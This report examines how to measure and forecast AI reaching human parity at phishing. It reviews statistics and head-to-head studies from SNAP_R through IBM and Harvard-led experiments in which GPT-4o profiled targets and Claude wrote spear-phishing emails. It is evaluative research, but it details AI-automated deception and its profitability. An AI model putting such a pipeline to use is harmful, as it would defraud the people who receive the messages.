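# When AI matches people at phishing: measuring and forecasting a human-parity crossing on a deceptive task

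## What it means for AI to match people at phishing

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up information. Attackers often use email, but also text messages and phone calls. The FBI's complaint centre received 191,561 reports of phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than of any other cybercrime (cited in the 2026 revision of *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024). For about a decade researchers, and more recently security companies, have tested whether AI systems can write such messages as well as people do. The most direct method is to send AI-written and human-written messages to real recipients and count how many people each kind fools.

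The results conflict. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (Hoxhunt, 2025) put the AI of Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, 24% ahead of its human experts in March 2025. But *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), from the German university TU Braunschweig, reported that 24.2% of recipients clicked on human-written targeted emails and 10.0% on AI-written ones. Both findings could be right, because they depend on who wrote the emails, who received them and how the results were counted. The claim that AI "matches" people means little without these details.

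### Phishing and how researchers simulate it

Every phishing message uses a story as its lure, such as a password reset or a conference invitation. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) list three things that usually come with the lure: an action for the recipient to take, a reason to comply (often urgency), and a link or other means of taking the action.

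In generic phishing, an attacker sends the same message to many people, whereas a spear phishing message is written for a particular recipient, using information about that person's job, research or hobbies. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Spear phishing has been expensive because somebody had to read up on each target, work that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might take over.

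A lateral phishing message seems to come from inside the recipient's organisation, so it exploits the trust between colleagues. It doesn't have to be personalised. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment on about 9,000 university employees, reviews earlier research which found that most attackers relied on generic content. An AI system could therefore match people at generic or lateral phishing and still be much worse than them at spear phishing.

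Much of the field evidence comes from phishing simulations, in which an organisation's staff receive harmless phishing messages as training or research. The Braunschweig experiment followed the usual sequence. Staff first received a briefing that announced an upcoming exercise and linked to training material but didn't give the dates. A week later, the researchers began sending the emails from an outside server that the university's spam filter was set to allow. They sent them during working hours over two weeks. Each link contained a random code so that the server could count clicks without recording who had clicked. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the exercise and taught the signs of phishing. A week after the last email, everyone received a debriefing message saying that the exercise was over.

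The click rate, which Hoxhunt calls the failure rate, is the share of recipients who click. Because the Braunschweig messages did not have to pass the spam filter, their click rates measure how people behave once a message has reached them, not how many messages would get through.

### One result in three forms

Write p(AI) for the click rate of the AI-written messages and p(human) for that of the human-written ones. The parity ratio is

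R = p(AI) / p(human)

and it equals 1 when the two sides do equally well. Its natural logarithm, ln R, equals 0 at that point, and so does the plain difference p(AI) − p(human), which researchers give in percentage points.

Suppose a company sends an AI-written phishing message to a random half of 2,000 employees and a human-written one to the other half. Sixty people click on the AI's message and fifty on the human's.

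| Form | Calculation | Result | Value at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio | 6.0% / 5.0% | 1.20 | 1 |
| Log ratio | ln 1.20 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Difference | 6.0% − 5.0% | 1.0 percentage point | 0 |

The same result can accurately be described as AI being 20% more effective or as AI fooling one more employee in every hundred. If the click rates had been 30% and 25%, the ratio would still be 1.20, but the difference would be five percentage points. The ratio is better for judging who writes the stronger message, while the difference is better for judging how many more people fall for it.

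Taking the logarithm of the ratio makes the gap between AI and the human the same size whichever one is the baseline. In the invented data, AI is 20% more effective than the human, but the human is only 17% less effective than AI, since 50/60 is 0.83. On the log scale, these differences become +0.18 and −0.18. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, gives the general case. A halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) should cancel out, but their average is 1.25, while their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to 0. Logs are therefore the better scale for following the ratio over several years or pooling it across studies.

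All three forms are estimates, and chance alone could have moved a few clicks from one side to the other. LibreTexts' *Difference of two proportions* gives the usual standard error, from which the 95% confidence interval for the difference follows:

p(AI) − p(human) ± 1.96 × √[ p(AI)(1 − p(AI))/n(AI) + p(human)(1 − p(human))/n(human) ]

Here n(AI) and n(human) are the numbers of recipients on each side. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference. For the invented company, the interval runs from −1.0 to +3.0 points. The matching interval for R, calculated on the log scale and converted back, runs from 0.83 to 1.73. Even with two thousand emails, then, AI could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth worse than the human to almost three-quarters better. The intervals are this wide because precision at low click rates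 depends mostly on the number of clicks, and there were only 110.

The formula works only if recipients respond independently of one another and enough of them click. A Macmillan statistics textbook recommends it only when each group has at least ten successes and ten failures. It is also the least trustworthy of the common methods in the conditions typical of small phishing studies. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* (Bai, Komorowski and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the intervals of 213 antibiotic trials by five methods. The methods diverged most in trials with at most 100 patients per group and success rates above 90%, which is mathematically equivalent to a click rate below 10%. The simple formula supported the claim that the new treatment was no worse than the old in 17 of 18 such trials, and the more careful Newcombe method supported it in 14.

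### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

The invented company's interval includes zero, so its result is not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that AI has matched people. The same argument has already come up in machine translation. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), a Microsoft team defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations, and said its system had reached parity.

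Under that definition, a smaller sample makes parity easier to reach. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), which calls parity "a matter of definition", gives an example from German–English translation: text was missing from 1 of 150 human-translated segments and 5 of 150 machine-translated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant on the standard test. That result could mean either that there was no real difference or that 150 segments were too few to detect one.

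In a phishing study, Francia and colleagues showed 25 people personalised text messages. The participants intended to click 28.0% of the time when OpenAI's model GPT-4 had written the message and 21.3% of the time when a student had. The 95% interval for the difference ranged from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's, so the result is compatible with either a tie or a large lead for GPT-4.

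Showing that two things are practically equal requires an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the common version, which consists of two one-sided tests. Before seeing the data, the researchers set a margin, the range of differences too small to matter. They then test whether they can rule out a true difference above that range, and whether they can rule out one below it. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, which in practice means that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

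The width of the margin is a judgement about consequences that no formula supplies. Drug regulators accept a generic medicine as equivalent when the 90% interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The invented company would fail that test, because its 90% interval for R runs from 0.88 to 1.63, far past the upper limit. The company has shown neither a difference nor a match, a result that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls undetermined. Lakens also notes that a very large study can find a statistically significant difference that lies wholly within the margin. An AI lead of 3% across a million emails, for example, might be real but too small to matter.

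Proving equivalence takes a large sample. If 5% of people click, a study would need about 6,500 recipients on each side for an 80% chance of confirming a true tie within the 0.80–1.25 margin. At a click rate of 2.5%, it would need about twice as many. These estimates apply the sample-size approximation that Lakens gives to log ratios.

A defender may only need evidence that AI is not much *worse* than people, which is easier to show. That depends only on the lower end of the interval, which in the invented data is 0.88, above the threshold of 0.80. The same 110 clicks therefore show that AI is at most 20% worse than people, but they don't show that it is better or that it is equal. Even a ratio convincingly above 1 would describe only one occasion. For forecasting, a crossing requires the parity ratio to rise above 1 and stay there under comparable conditions.

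### The choices inside the word

The hardest part of this definition to satisfy is "comparable conditions". The human baseline, meaning how well the human-written messages in a study perform, depends first on who wrote them. Hoxhunt used what it calls elite red teams, which are groups of security professionals whom an organisation hires to attack it as a test. In Braunschweig, a single senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote all the human spear phishing. The students in the text-message study were novices working against the clock, and Francia and colleagues state that they do not represent professional social engineers. An AI system that equals those students has met a much lower standard than one that equals a red team. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how much time and what resources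 their human participants had, because a badly supported human sample sets the baseline artificially low and makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The same reasoning applies in other fields. In translation, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) retested Microsoft's claim with fresh translations from a second professional vendor, so that the result no longer depended on one set of humans.

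It is harder to decide how much time each side should get. IBM reported that its professional social engineers typically need about 16 hours to craft a phishing email, compared with five minutes for its AI-written one. The Braunschweig researcher had five minutes per target for reading and two for writing. Equal time makes sense for comparing writing skill. To measure what an attacker can achieve, each side should probably work as it would in a real campaign, and the result should include the hours each spent.

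The human and AI writers also need the same information, or a study measures their research instead of their writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a Harvard-led experiment with 101 participants, the human experts' emails were only semi-personalised, presenting one cross-disciplinary project that would suit a wide range of research interests. Any gap in results between those emails and individually tailored AI messages combines the effects of authorship and personalisation. The Braunschweig design avoided this by giving the human author the same information as the models.

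The AI side of the comparison varies as much as the human side. In 2023, Hoxhunt tested ChatGPT 3.5 with a single prompt. By late 2024, the company was running an agent that received each user's role and country, and its developers kept refining it. Czybik and colleagues chose small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that an attacker could run on private hardware. They describe their click rates as a lower bound, so their 10.0% is not an estimate of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

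The recipients also matter. Hoxhunt's recipients were employees of its customers and were already in its training programme. Braunschweig's recipients had access to regular training and had received a warning shortly before.

Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. The usual measure is clicks, but Hoxhunt also records whether a user reports the message or misses it. A message that draws more clicks may also draw more reports, which would alert defenders sooner. Instead of measuring clicks, Francia and colleagues asked people about their intentions. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) states that its survey, in which people knowingly judged simulated messages, was not designed to estimate operational success. Chen and colleagues warn that convincing text does not prove that phishing is effective, and that people who recognise a message as phishing, or as AI-written, may still click. Even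 a click is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to get a password or payment.

### Why phishing is not an exam

For most abilities, there is a settled method for comparing AI with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for exam-like tests, proposes giving humans and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools, and taking the human baseline from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Equal conditions are just as desirable for phishing, but the average adult is an odd baseline for a crime that specialists commit.

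The deeper difference is that an exam question has an answer key and stays equally hard from year to year, while a phishing message can be scored only by how its recipient reacts. Falling for one lure and seeing the training page changes how that person reacts to the next.

Some data suggest that people are getting better at spotting phishing, though none of it is conclusive. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes that the click rate on Hoxhunt's human-written messages fell from 4.2% in March 2023 to 2.25% in March 2025, and interprets this as trained users becoming almost twice as good at spotting them. In Braunschweig, a generic password lure modelled on earlier exercises drew 4.1% of recipients, down from 5.3% and 7.0% for its predecessors in 2024. Czybik and colleagues suggest growing awareness, but add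 that holidays and inactive accounts may explain part of the drop. Training may also have contributed less than its vendors claim. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) summarises healthcare research that found it less effective than many had believed.

The email people receive is also changing. Osterman Research observes that office workers now use AI to write their email. AI-written phishing may blend in better as a result, or readers may come to treat flawless prose as a warning sign. Either way, the same model with the same prompt could score differently next year.

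Testing both kinds of message at the same time on the same population removes part of the problem. If everyone becomes twice as careful, both click rates halve and R does not change. But this works only when the added caution applies equally to both kinds, and Hoxhunt's data suggest that it does not. In November 2024, its AI did better than the red team against novices and worse against experienced users. A company could therefore push its parity ratio past 1 by signing up many new customers, even if neither the AI nor the red team had improved.

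## The first head-to-head tests, 2016 to 2023

Researchers were testing machines against people at phishing years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In their 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, Seymour and Tully introduced SNAP_R, a program that wrote and posted phishing messages on Twitter without human help. They also tested it against a journalist. Singapore's government technology agency ran its own contest in 2021 and IBM did so in 2023, both with AI systems that wrote far better English than SNAP_R.

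### A program against a journalist

Seymour and Tully worked for ZeroFOX, a security company. SNAP_R began by grouping Twitter users by their profiles and selecting those who seemed easy to fool or especially valuable as targets, such as chief executives. It then found a topic the target often posted about and used a neural network to write a short post about it, with a link. Because this was a test, the link led to Google.

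The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design that retains information about earlier words as it chooses the next one. Training it on more than two million tweets took five and a half days on a rented computer at 65 cents an hour, or about $86. Its grammar was bad, but in a white paper for the same talk, Seymour and Tully argued that this hardly mattered on Twitter, where people were used to broken English in posts of at most 140 characters. Readers were less forgiving in email, where Honey-Phish, an earlier program that tried to trick phishers themselves, got two responses to 41 messages.

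The contest lasted two hours. The human competitor, whom Gizmodo identified as the Forbes writer Thomas Fox-Brewster, pasted ready-made messages to people who used particular hashtags. SNAP_R got 275 clicks, 5.6 times Fox-Brewster's 49. Who did better per message depends on how many messages Fox-Brewster sent, and the researchers have published two different numbers. They gave about 200 in their 2016 slides and 129 in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018).

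| | Messages | Clicks | Click rate | Parity ratio (SNAP_R / human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP_R | 819 | 275 | 33.6% | |
| Human, 2018 paper | 129 | 49 | 38.0% | 0.88 |
| Human, 2016 slides | about 200 | 49 | about 24.5% | 1.37 |

The later number is probably better, since it is exact and Gizmodo also reported it. By that number, the journalist had a slightly higher success rate per message, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points in the journalist's favour to 5 in SNAP_R's, so the result is compatible with a tie. If the true number was 200, SNAP_R led by 9 points, with an interval from 2 to 16. Gizmodo credited SNAP_R with a "substantially better conversion rate", although the journalist's rate was higher by the counts in the same article. SNAP_R clearly won on volume, sending about six times as many messages as the journalist, and it would have sent more if Twitter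 had not limited how fast a program could post.

The click counts are upper limits because software also opens links, as when social networks check them against blacklists. In a pilot with 90 posts, every link had visitors, but Seymour and Tully could confidently attribute only 30% to people and put the maximum at 66%. If the contest's counts were inflated to the same degree, fewer than half of the 275 clicks might have come from people. That would matter less for the parity ratio if automatic visits inflated both sides' counts equally.

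The conditions favoured neither side consistently. SNAP_R normally posted at the hour when its target was most active. The researchers switched this feature off for the contest, although the click rate dropped drastically without it. But SNAP_R also tailored each post to its recipient, and it did only about as well per message as the journalist, who pasted the same generic text repeatedly. Seymour and Tully cited a success rate of 45% for manual spear phishing in earlier research, well above SNAP_R's rate in the contest. They nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the system outperformed "humans manually performing the same task", which is true only of the total.

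### GPT-3 against a red team's usual methods

Five years later, an attacker no longer had to train a network, because OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, for six cents per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021) at GovTech, Singapore's Government Technology Agency, replaced the manual steps of a red-team phishing exercise with commercial AI services.

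One of those services, Humantic AI, is sold to companies to help with sales and recruitment. It estimated personality traits such as steadiness and attention to detail from a person's LinkedIn profile, tweets or blog posts, and advised on how to approach that person, for instance by being formal and objective. The team turned this advice into plain-English instructions for GPT-3, which wrote the email. The team then had to choose among the drafts and correct them, so the "AI" side of the contest was GPT-3 with human editors. One draft contained an invented link and a deadline that had already passed.

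GovTech ran the test in three authorised phishing exercises, each with up to two stages. The first stage was mass phishing, in which the AI and human methods each had 152 targets, split across the exercises into groups of 25, 117 and 10. In the second stage, the AI side sent spear phishing to only 17 people, whom the first stage had identified as susceptible, in groups of five, ten and two.

According to SC Media's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input*, Lim told the Black Hat conference that the AI method "significantly outperformed" the manual one in two of the three exercises. The manual method very narrowly won the other. Lim may have meant "significantly" in its everyday sense, because samples this small can only detect large differences. If 12 of 117 people in the largest exercise had clicked on the human-written email, the AI-written one would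 have needed 23 clicks, almost twice as many, for the 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. In the smallest exercise, each person accounted for ten percentage points of the click rate.

The most striking numbers came from the spear phishing, where Lim said the AI method reached a click rate of 60% in the first exercise. If that exercise was the one with five people in its second stage, 60% means three people, all of whom the researchers had picked because they were easy to fool. Browsers also flagged the AI side's phishing site as dangerous during part of this stage, so its results may understate the quality of its writing.

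More importantly, the spear phishing had no human baseline. The human-written emails had done so poorly in the first stage that the team did not follow them with spear phishing. GovTech's result is therefore evidence, from small samples, that edited GPT-3 emails could beat a red team's ordinary mass phishing. It can't show whether GPT-3 with a personality profile would beat a person who had studied the same target.

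### IBM's two emails

IBM's test in 2023 was larger and simpler. Its X-Force Red security team wrote one phishing email and had ChatGPT write another. Axios' *ChatGPT-written phishing emails are already scary good* (2023) reported that about 1,600 employees of a global healthcare company took part, with half receiving each email. Of those who received the human-written email, 14% clicked, compared with 11% for ChatGPT's, a parity ratio of 0.79.

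IBM declared the humans the winners "by the narrowest of margins". With 800 people per group, the percentages correspond to about 112 and 88 clicks, and the 95% interval for the human lead is

3.0 ± 1.96 × √[ (0.14 × 0.86)/800 + (0.11 × 0.89)/800 ] × 100 = 3.0 ± 3.2 percentage points

or from −0.2 to 6.2. The interval for the parity ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.02. Both just include a tie, so the clicks point towards a human win without establishing one. Rounding adds to the doubt, since 14% and 11% could conceal a gap of anywhere from two to four points, and a gap of four would be statistically significant.

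The rates at which recipients flagged emails as suspicious got less attention but are firmer evidence in favor of the human email. SecurityWeek's *The $64k Question* reported that recipients flagged 52% of the human-written emails, compared with 59% of ChatGPT's. The interval for that seven-point difference runs from about 2 to 12 points, which excludes zero. It is still uncertain whether ChatGPT's email deceived fewer people.

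Both emails did better than the company's usual phishing simulations, monthly exercises that used templates and had an average click rate of 8% (TechRepublic, 2023). X-Force Red's winning email did worse than the team's 18% average across its work. The result might have been different elsewhere. IBM had recruited three organisations, but two withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many employees to fall for them.

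### Why IBM's email won, if it did

IBM gave three reasons for the human win: emotional intelligence, personalisation and a shorter subject line. Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, told Axios that ChatGPT's email "still kind of felt cold and robotic". All three reasons are plausible, but comparing two emails can't show which of them mattered. The emails also differed in topic, supposed sender and what they asked people to do. Any of these differences could have produced a three-point gap. So could the luck of which email each side happened to send, and the interval above does not account for that.

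IBM could have tested the effect of the subject line by sending ChatGPT's email to a third group with a short subject line. Testing the effect of emotional intelligence would have been harder, because each side would have had to write many emails with the same lure and facts, so that only the writing differed.

In IBM's test, the two emails drew on very different facts. X-Force Red had searched public sources and found that the company had recently launched a wellness programme, that employees liked it, and who ran it. Its email posed as a survey about that programme. The team considered surveys risky because people often ignore or distrust them, and used one only because its research made the story so credible. ChatGPT worked from the general concerns of healthcare employees and wrote about career advancement. As an example of the humans' emotional intelligence, IBM said they had chosen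 something real within the organisation while the AI had chosen a broad topic. But the humans had an advantage in information, and a person who knew nothing about the company might have written something just as broad.

Carruthers' later comments fit this reading. In Kosinski and Carruthers' *With generative AI, social engineering gets more dangerous—and harder to spot*, she recalls thinking in 2022 that AI could not replace her until it could understand a person and build a campaign around them. Two and a half years later she was worried, and the article cites models that can search the web and agents that can act on the results. Such models can do the research that ChatGPT's email lacked in 2023, whether or not they also write more warmly.

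The AI email took more human work than the reported five minutes. Carruthers told SecurityWeek that she had spent hours working out which prompts were effective, and that her first ones "were garbage". This preparation can be reused, so five minutes may be a fair estimate for the next email. But IBM's 11% is for ChatGPT prompted by a professional, and an attacker without her experience might have got a worse email from the same model.

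### A lead that went backwards

In 2021, GovTech reported that GPT-3 outperformed humans at phishing, but two years later ChatGPT, a newer and stronger model, lost to IBM's team. By 2025 it was nonetheless common to describe this history as steady progress. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*, for example, starts in 2023 with IBM's result and Hoxhunt's finding that its AI was 31% less effective than its red teams, then follows Hoxhunt's AI as it catches up and overtakes them.

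AI had the reported lead in 2021 and humans had it in 2023, even though the models had improved in between. The most likely reason is that the tests compared AI with different human emails. GovTech compared its edited AI emails with mass phishing that did badly by the team's own account, whereas IBM compared its ChatGPT email with one that professionals had based on research into the company. Chance may also have contributed, because few people clicked in either test. Anyone who took the 2021 result as a lasting crossing would have had to withdraw the claim in 2023.

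## Two Harvard-led experiments, 2023 and 2024

In IBM's test, the human side had both a better writer and better information, and comparing one email from each side couldn't separate their effects. In the same year, a Harvard-led study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), used a design that could, at least in principle. The researchers sent phishing emails to 112 volunteers in four groups. One group got an existing phishing email, one got an email written by GPT-4, one got an email that people wrote using a set of expert rules, and one got an email that GPT-4 wrote when prompted with the same rules. A year later, much the same team let AI systems research each target as well as write the email.

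### GPT-4 against the V-Triad

The expert rules were the V-Triad, which Arun Vishwanath had set out in the 2022 book *The Weakest Link*. Vishwanath is a phishing researcher and co-author of both experiments. The rules derive from real phishing emails and cover three qualities. Credibility is whether a message looks legitimate. Compatibility is whether it makes sense for this person to receive it now. A flawless email about next term's timetable will fail if it reaches a student at a different university. Customizability is whether the message, and any page it links to, behaves as the recipient expects.

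The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists and flyers on and around campuses, offering a $5 gift card. Volunteers answered four questions about their activities, the brands they bought and the emails they liked or disliked. They agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned only afterwards that these were phishing and that the researchers had tracked their clicks. Many bots also signed up, so the researchers excluded anyone who finished the survey in under 30 seconds.

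All four emails targeted customers of the same coffee chain, and the three written for the experiment offered a gift card. Anyone who didn't click got the same email again three days later. These conditions favored clicking much more than an office would, because the recipients had signed up for marketing and had two chances to click. Their click rates therefore can't be compared with IBM's 14% and 11%, but the groups can still be compared with each other.

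| Email | Clicked, all recipients | Clicked, active recipients | Parity ratio against the V-Triad email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% | |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| People using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% | 1 |
| GPT-4 and the V-Triad | 43% | 81% | 0.62 to 1.03 |

GPT-4 on its own clearly lost. With about 28 people per group, the 95% interval for its 39-point deficit runs from roughly 15 to 63 points. But the team generated its email with a short request, chosen after trying several, and the email left out the name of the recipients' university, which the V-Triad email included. The researchers found that a small change to the request fixed this. The people who wrote the V-Triad email had also added a logo and a button and shortened the text. GPT-4's 30% therefore came from a brief request without the expert rules, and it may understate how well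 the model could write.

### Why the results are ranges

Each rate in the study is a range because the researchers calculated it twice. The lower figure includes all participants, while the higher one includes only "active" participants, meaning those who either clicked or later explained why they hadn't. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the follow-up email and claimed their reward, and some said they seldom checked their inbox.

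The combined email trailed the V-Triad email by 26 points among all recipients but led by two points among active ones. If each group had 28 people, about 12 clicked on the combined email. Its 81% click rate among active recipients then means that only about 15 people counted as active, compared with about 24 in the V-Triad group.

The lower figures are safer for comparing writers. Random assignment should have spread the people who ignore their email fairly evenly over the four groups, but the definition of "active" partly undoes that balance. Everyone who clicks automatically counts as active, whereas someone who reads the email, distrusts it and then ignores the follow-up is excluded. *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), the version for the journal IEEE Access, nevertheless concluded that the semi-automated approach "performed as well or better than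 humans", which is true only of the active participants.

Two other oddities in the emails probably matter less. The emails came from a researcher's personal Gmail account under a changed display name, and eight people remarked on the address. A footer also said the message was part of a research study, which one person mentioned. Heiding and colleagues argue that neither affected the differences between groups, because both applied to every group. The participants' explanations were less consistent than the click rates, with some citing the free gift card as their reason for clicking and others as their reason for not clicking.

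### Handing over the research

In 2023 people still had to collect the information about the targets. The team estimated that an attacker would need 590 minutes to prepare a V-Triad campaign for 112 people. Most of that time was an allowance for researching the targets, which the team said it would try to automate next.

The resulting tool used two models from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as an agent, searched the web for a person, usually read two to five pages, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email to fit the profile. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88% of the profiles were accurate and sufficiently detailed. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person. The researchers graded the profiles themselves.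 They had also given the tool each volunteer's affiliation and field of work, which made people with common names much easier to find. An attacker with only a list of email addresses might do worse.

The 101 participants came from the same kinds of flyers and mailing lists and again expected marketing.

| Email | Clicks | Recipients | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 | 26 | 11.5% |
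| Human experts | 13 | 24 | 54.2% |
| AI, fully automated | 14 | 26 | 53.8% |
| AI with human help | 14 | 25 | 56.0% |

Heiding and colleagues give a count only for the human experts. The other counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages, and they add up to 101. The article elsewhere lists 25 fully automated emails and 26 with human help, but those group sizes can't produce the published rates of 53.8% and 56.0%, so the article probably swapped the two sizes.

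Human help made no visible difference in these counts. Each AI group had 14 clicks, and the two-point lead arose only because one group had one fewer person. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the assisted group, but three-quarters of those edits were minor, such as replacing a word. They concluded that human checking was already becoming redundant.

"Fully automated" refers only to how each email was produced. People wrote the instructions that Claude followed, a template of more than 2,000 characters based on the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence. They refined the template through extensive testing and kept it and the tool's code private. The automated emails therefore drew on much of the same expertise as the human ones.

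### How much a 54–54 tie shows

The AI's click rate was 0.3 points below the experts', and the 95% interval around that difference is

−0.3 ± 1.96 × √[ (0.538 × 0.462)/26 + (0.542 × 0.458)/24 ] × 100 = −0.3 ± 28 percentage points

The parity ratio is 0.99, but its interval runs from 0.60 to 1.66, so the AI could have been anywhere from 40% worse than the experts to 66% better. The study would have needed about 290 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of confirming a true tie within the margin that drug regulators use, 0.80 to 1.25.

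Assuming a large effect, the researchers calculated beforehand that they needed 100 to 125 participants in total. That was enough to compare AI with the control email, which it beat by 42 points, with an interval from about 20 to 65, but too few to compare two good emails. With 25 people per group and one group at 54%, the other would have to be about 35 points better or worse for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The article's phrase "on par with human experts" therefore describes this sample and doesn't establish equivalence.

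An error in the experts' email adds to the doubt. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link extended past the intended words through the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 people clicked (72%). Heiding and colleagues compare that rate with the 54% for the whole expert group, but that group includes the people who got faulty copies. Of the 13 people who got the email as intended, five clicked (38%).

If the mistake attracted clicks, the experts' score without it would have been closer to 38%, and AI was ahead. The researchers suggest that the large block of link text may have drawn attention, or that a visible mistake made the email seem more human. A larger link is also easier to click by accident. The difference could also be due to chance, since the interval for the gap between the two versions, about 34 ± 37 points, includes zero. One participant mentioned the error, and others called the email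 legitimate.

The 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reports that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity, by clicking or by claiming their reward within a week. Since 44 people clicked, only 16 were known to be active and didn't click. The other 41 may have seen the email and ignored it, or never opened it. The first experiment would have used the count of active participants to report a second, higher set of rates. The second experiment reports a single set, which is better for comparing groups but doesn't show how few people may have decided whether to click.

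### One email for everyone, or one for each person

The AI's emails were also more personalised than the experts'. Heiding and colleagues distinguish three levels of personalisation. At the lowest, the sender knows almost nothing about the recipient. At the middle level, the sender knows where the recipient studies or works, and on what. At the highest, the sender knows the recipient's latest projects, specific interests and collaborators. The AI's emails were at the highest level. Everyone in the experts' group received the same invitation to a cross-disciplinary project, which was at the middle level.

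The researchers did this to demonstrate that one well-aimed email can work on a small, uniform group, and because most earlier studies had used the middle level too. Writing individual emails would also have been slow. When two of the authors tried it on four targets, they spent about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 writing the email. The researchers warn that the shared email worked because everyone in the sample belonged to a university, and that it would probably fail on a mixed audience.

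All this is reasonable as a description of how attackers work, but it makes the tie hard to interpret. About 40% of the survey responses in the AI groups named personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group, yet the click rates were the same. Individual details may add little when a general offer already suits everyone. Or they may help, and the AI needed them to match a better-written email, in which case an expert with the same profiles would have beaten the AI. A fifth group, with human emails written from the AI's profiles, could have distinguished the two explanations.

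The click rates also don't measure whether an email gets past filters. The researchers discarded control emails that filters had blocked in a pilot, and report that filters blocked none of the AI emails. They also asked two models to judge how suspicious emails were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged every AI email from the experiment, all nine expert emails it saw, and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o flagged 55% of the expert emails but 15% of the AI ones. Nine expert emails are too few to rely on, but the results hint that filters may catch AI and expert emails at different rates even when readers click on them equally often.

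### Did AI catch up in a year?

GPT-4's emails reached 43% of the click rate of human-written emails in 2023, counting all recipients, and the automated system's emails reached 99% in 2024. The preprint called this a significant improvement and projected that AI would soon overtake the experts.

The 2024 system should be compared with the combined email from the first experiment, not with GPT-4 alone, because its instructions included the V-Triad. The combined email reached 62% of the human rate among all recipients and 103% among active ones. The 2024 system also had a profile of each person, which was not used for any email in 2023. The human email was also new, with a different lure and a click rate 15 points lower than that of the 2023 V-Triad email. The models very likely improved, but the change in the ratio doesn't show by how much.

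The researchers' own grades for the writing may be weaker evidence than they look. The researchers would have left 71% of the AI emails unchanged in 2024, compared with 25% in 2023, but the 2023 figures are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that they may rest on as few as four emails. The journal article's discussion also compares the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with the 25% from 2023, although the first figure is a grade for research and the second is a grade for writing. The article's table correctly gives no 2023 figure for research.

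The journal version appeared online in February 2026, in a volume dated June, but it reports the 2024 experiment with the same click rates, so it is not a test of 2026 models. It helpfully adds error bars to the click rates and moves the link error from the appendix into the results, but it drops the useful count of 60 active participants. It also renames the three parts of the V-Triad to visibility, vulnerability and volatility, and changes a wage in the profit calculation.

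### The fifty-fold profit

Even if AI only equals the experts per email, it could be far more profitable. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation raises the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times in large campaigns. Their model comes down to this:

profit per email = p × q × m − c − w × t

Here p is the click rate, q is the chance that a click leads to money, m is the average haul, c is the cost of computing and web domains, w is what the attacker could earn per hour in a job, and t is the hours of work per email. The researchers set m at $136, based on industry estimates. Nobody has good data on q, so they used the share of marketing clicks that lead to a sale, which ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry, with a median of 2.35%.

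At the median and at US wages, an AI email brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72. It costs five cents plus a minute of the attacker's time, worth 58 cents. That leaves $1.09 per email, or about $66 an hour more than the attacker would earn in an average job. An expert email brings in $1.73 but takes half an hour, which leaves the expert $31 an hour worse off than in that job.

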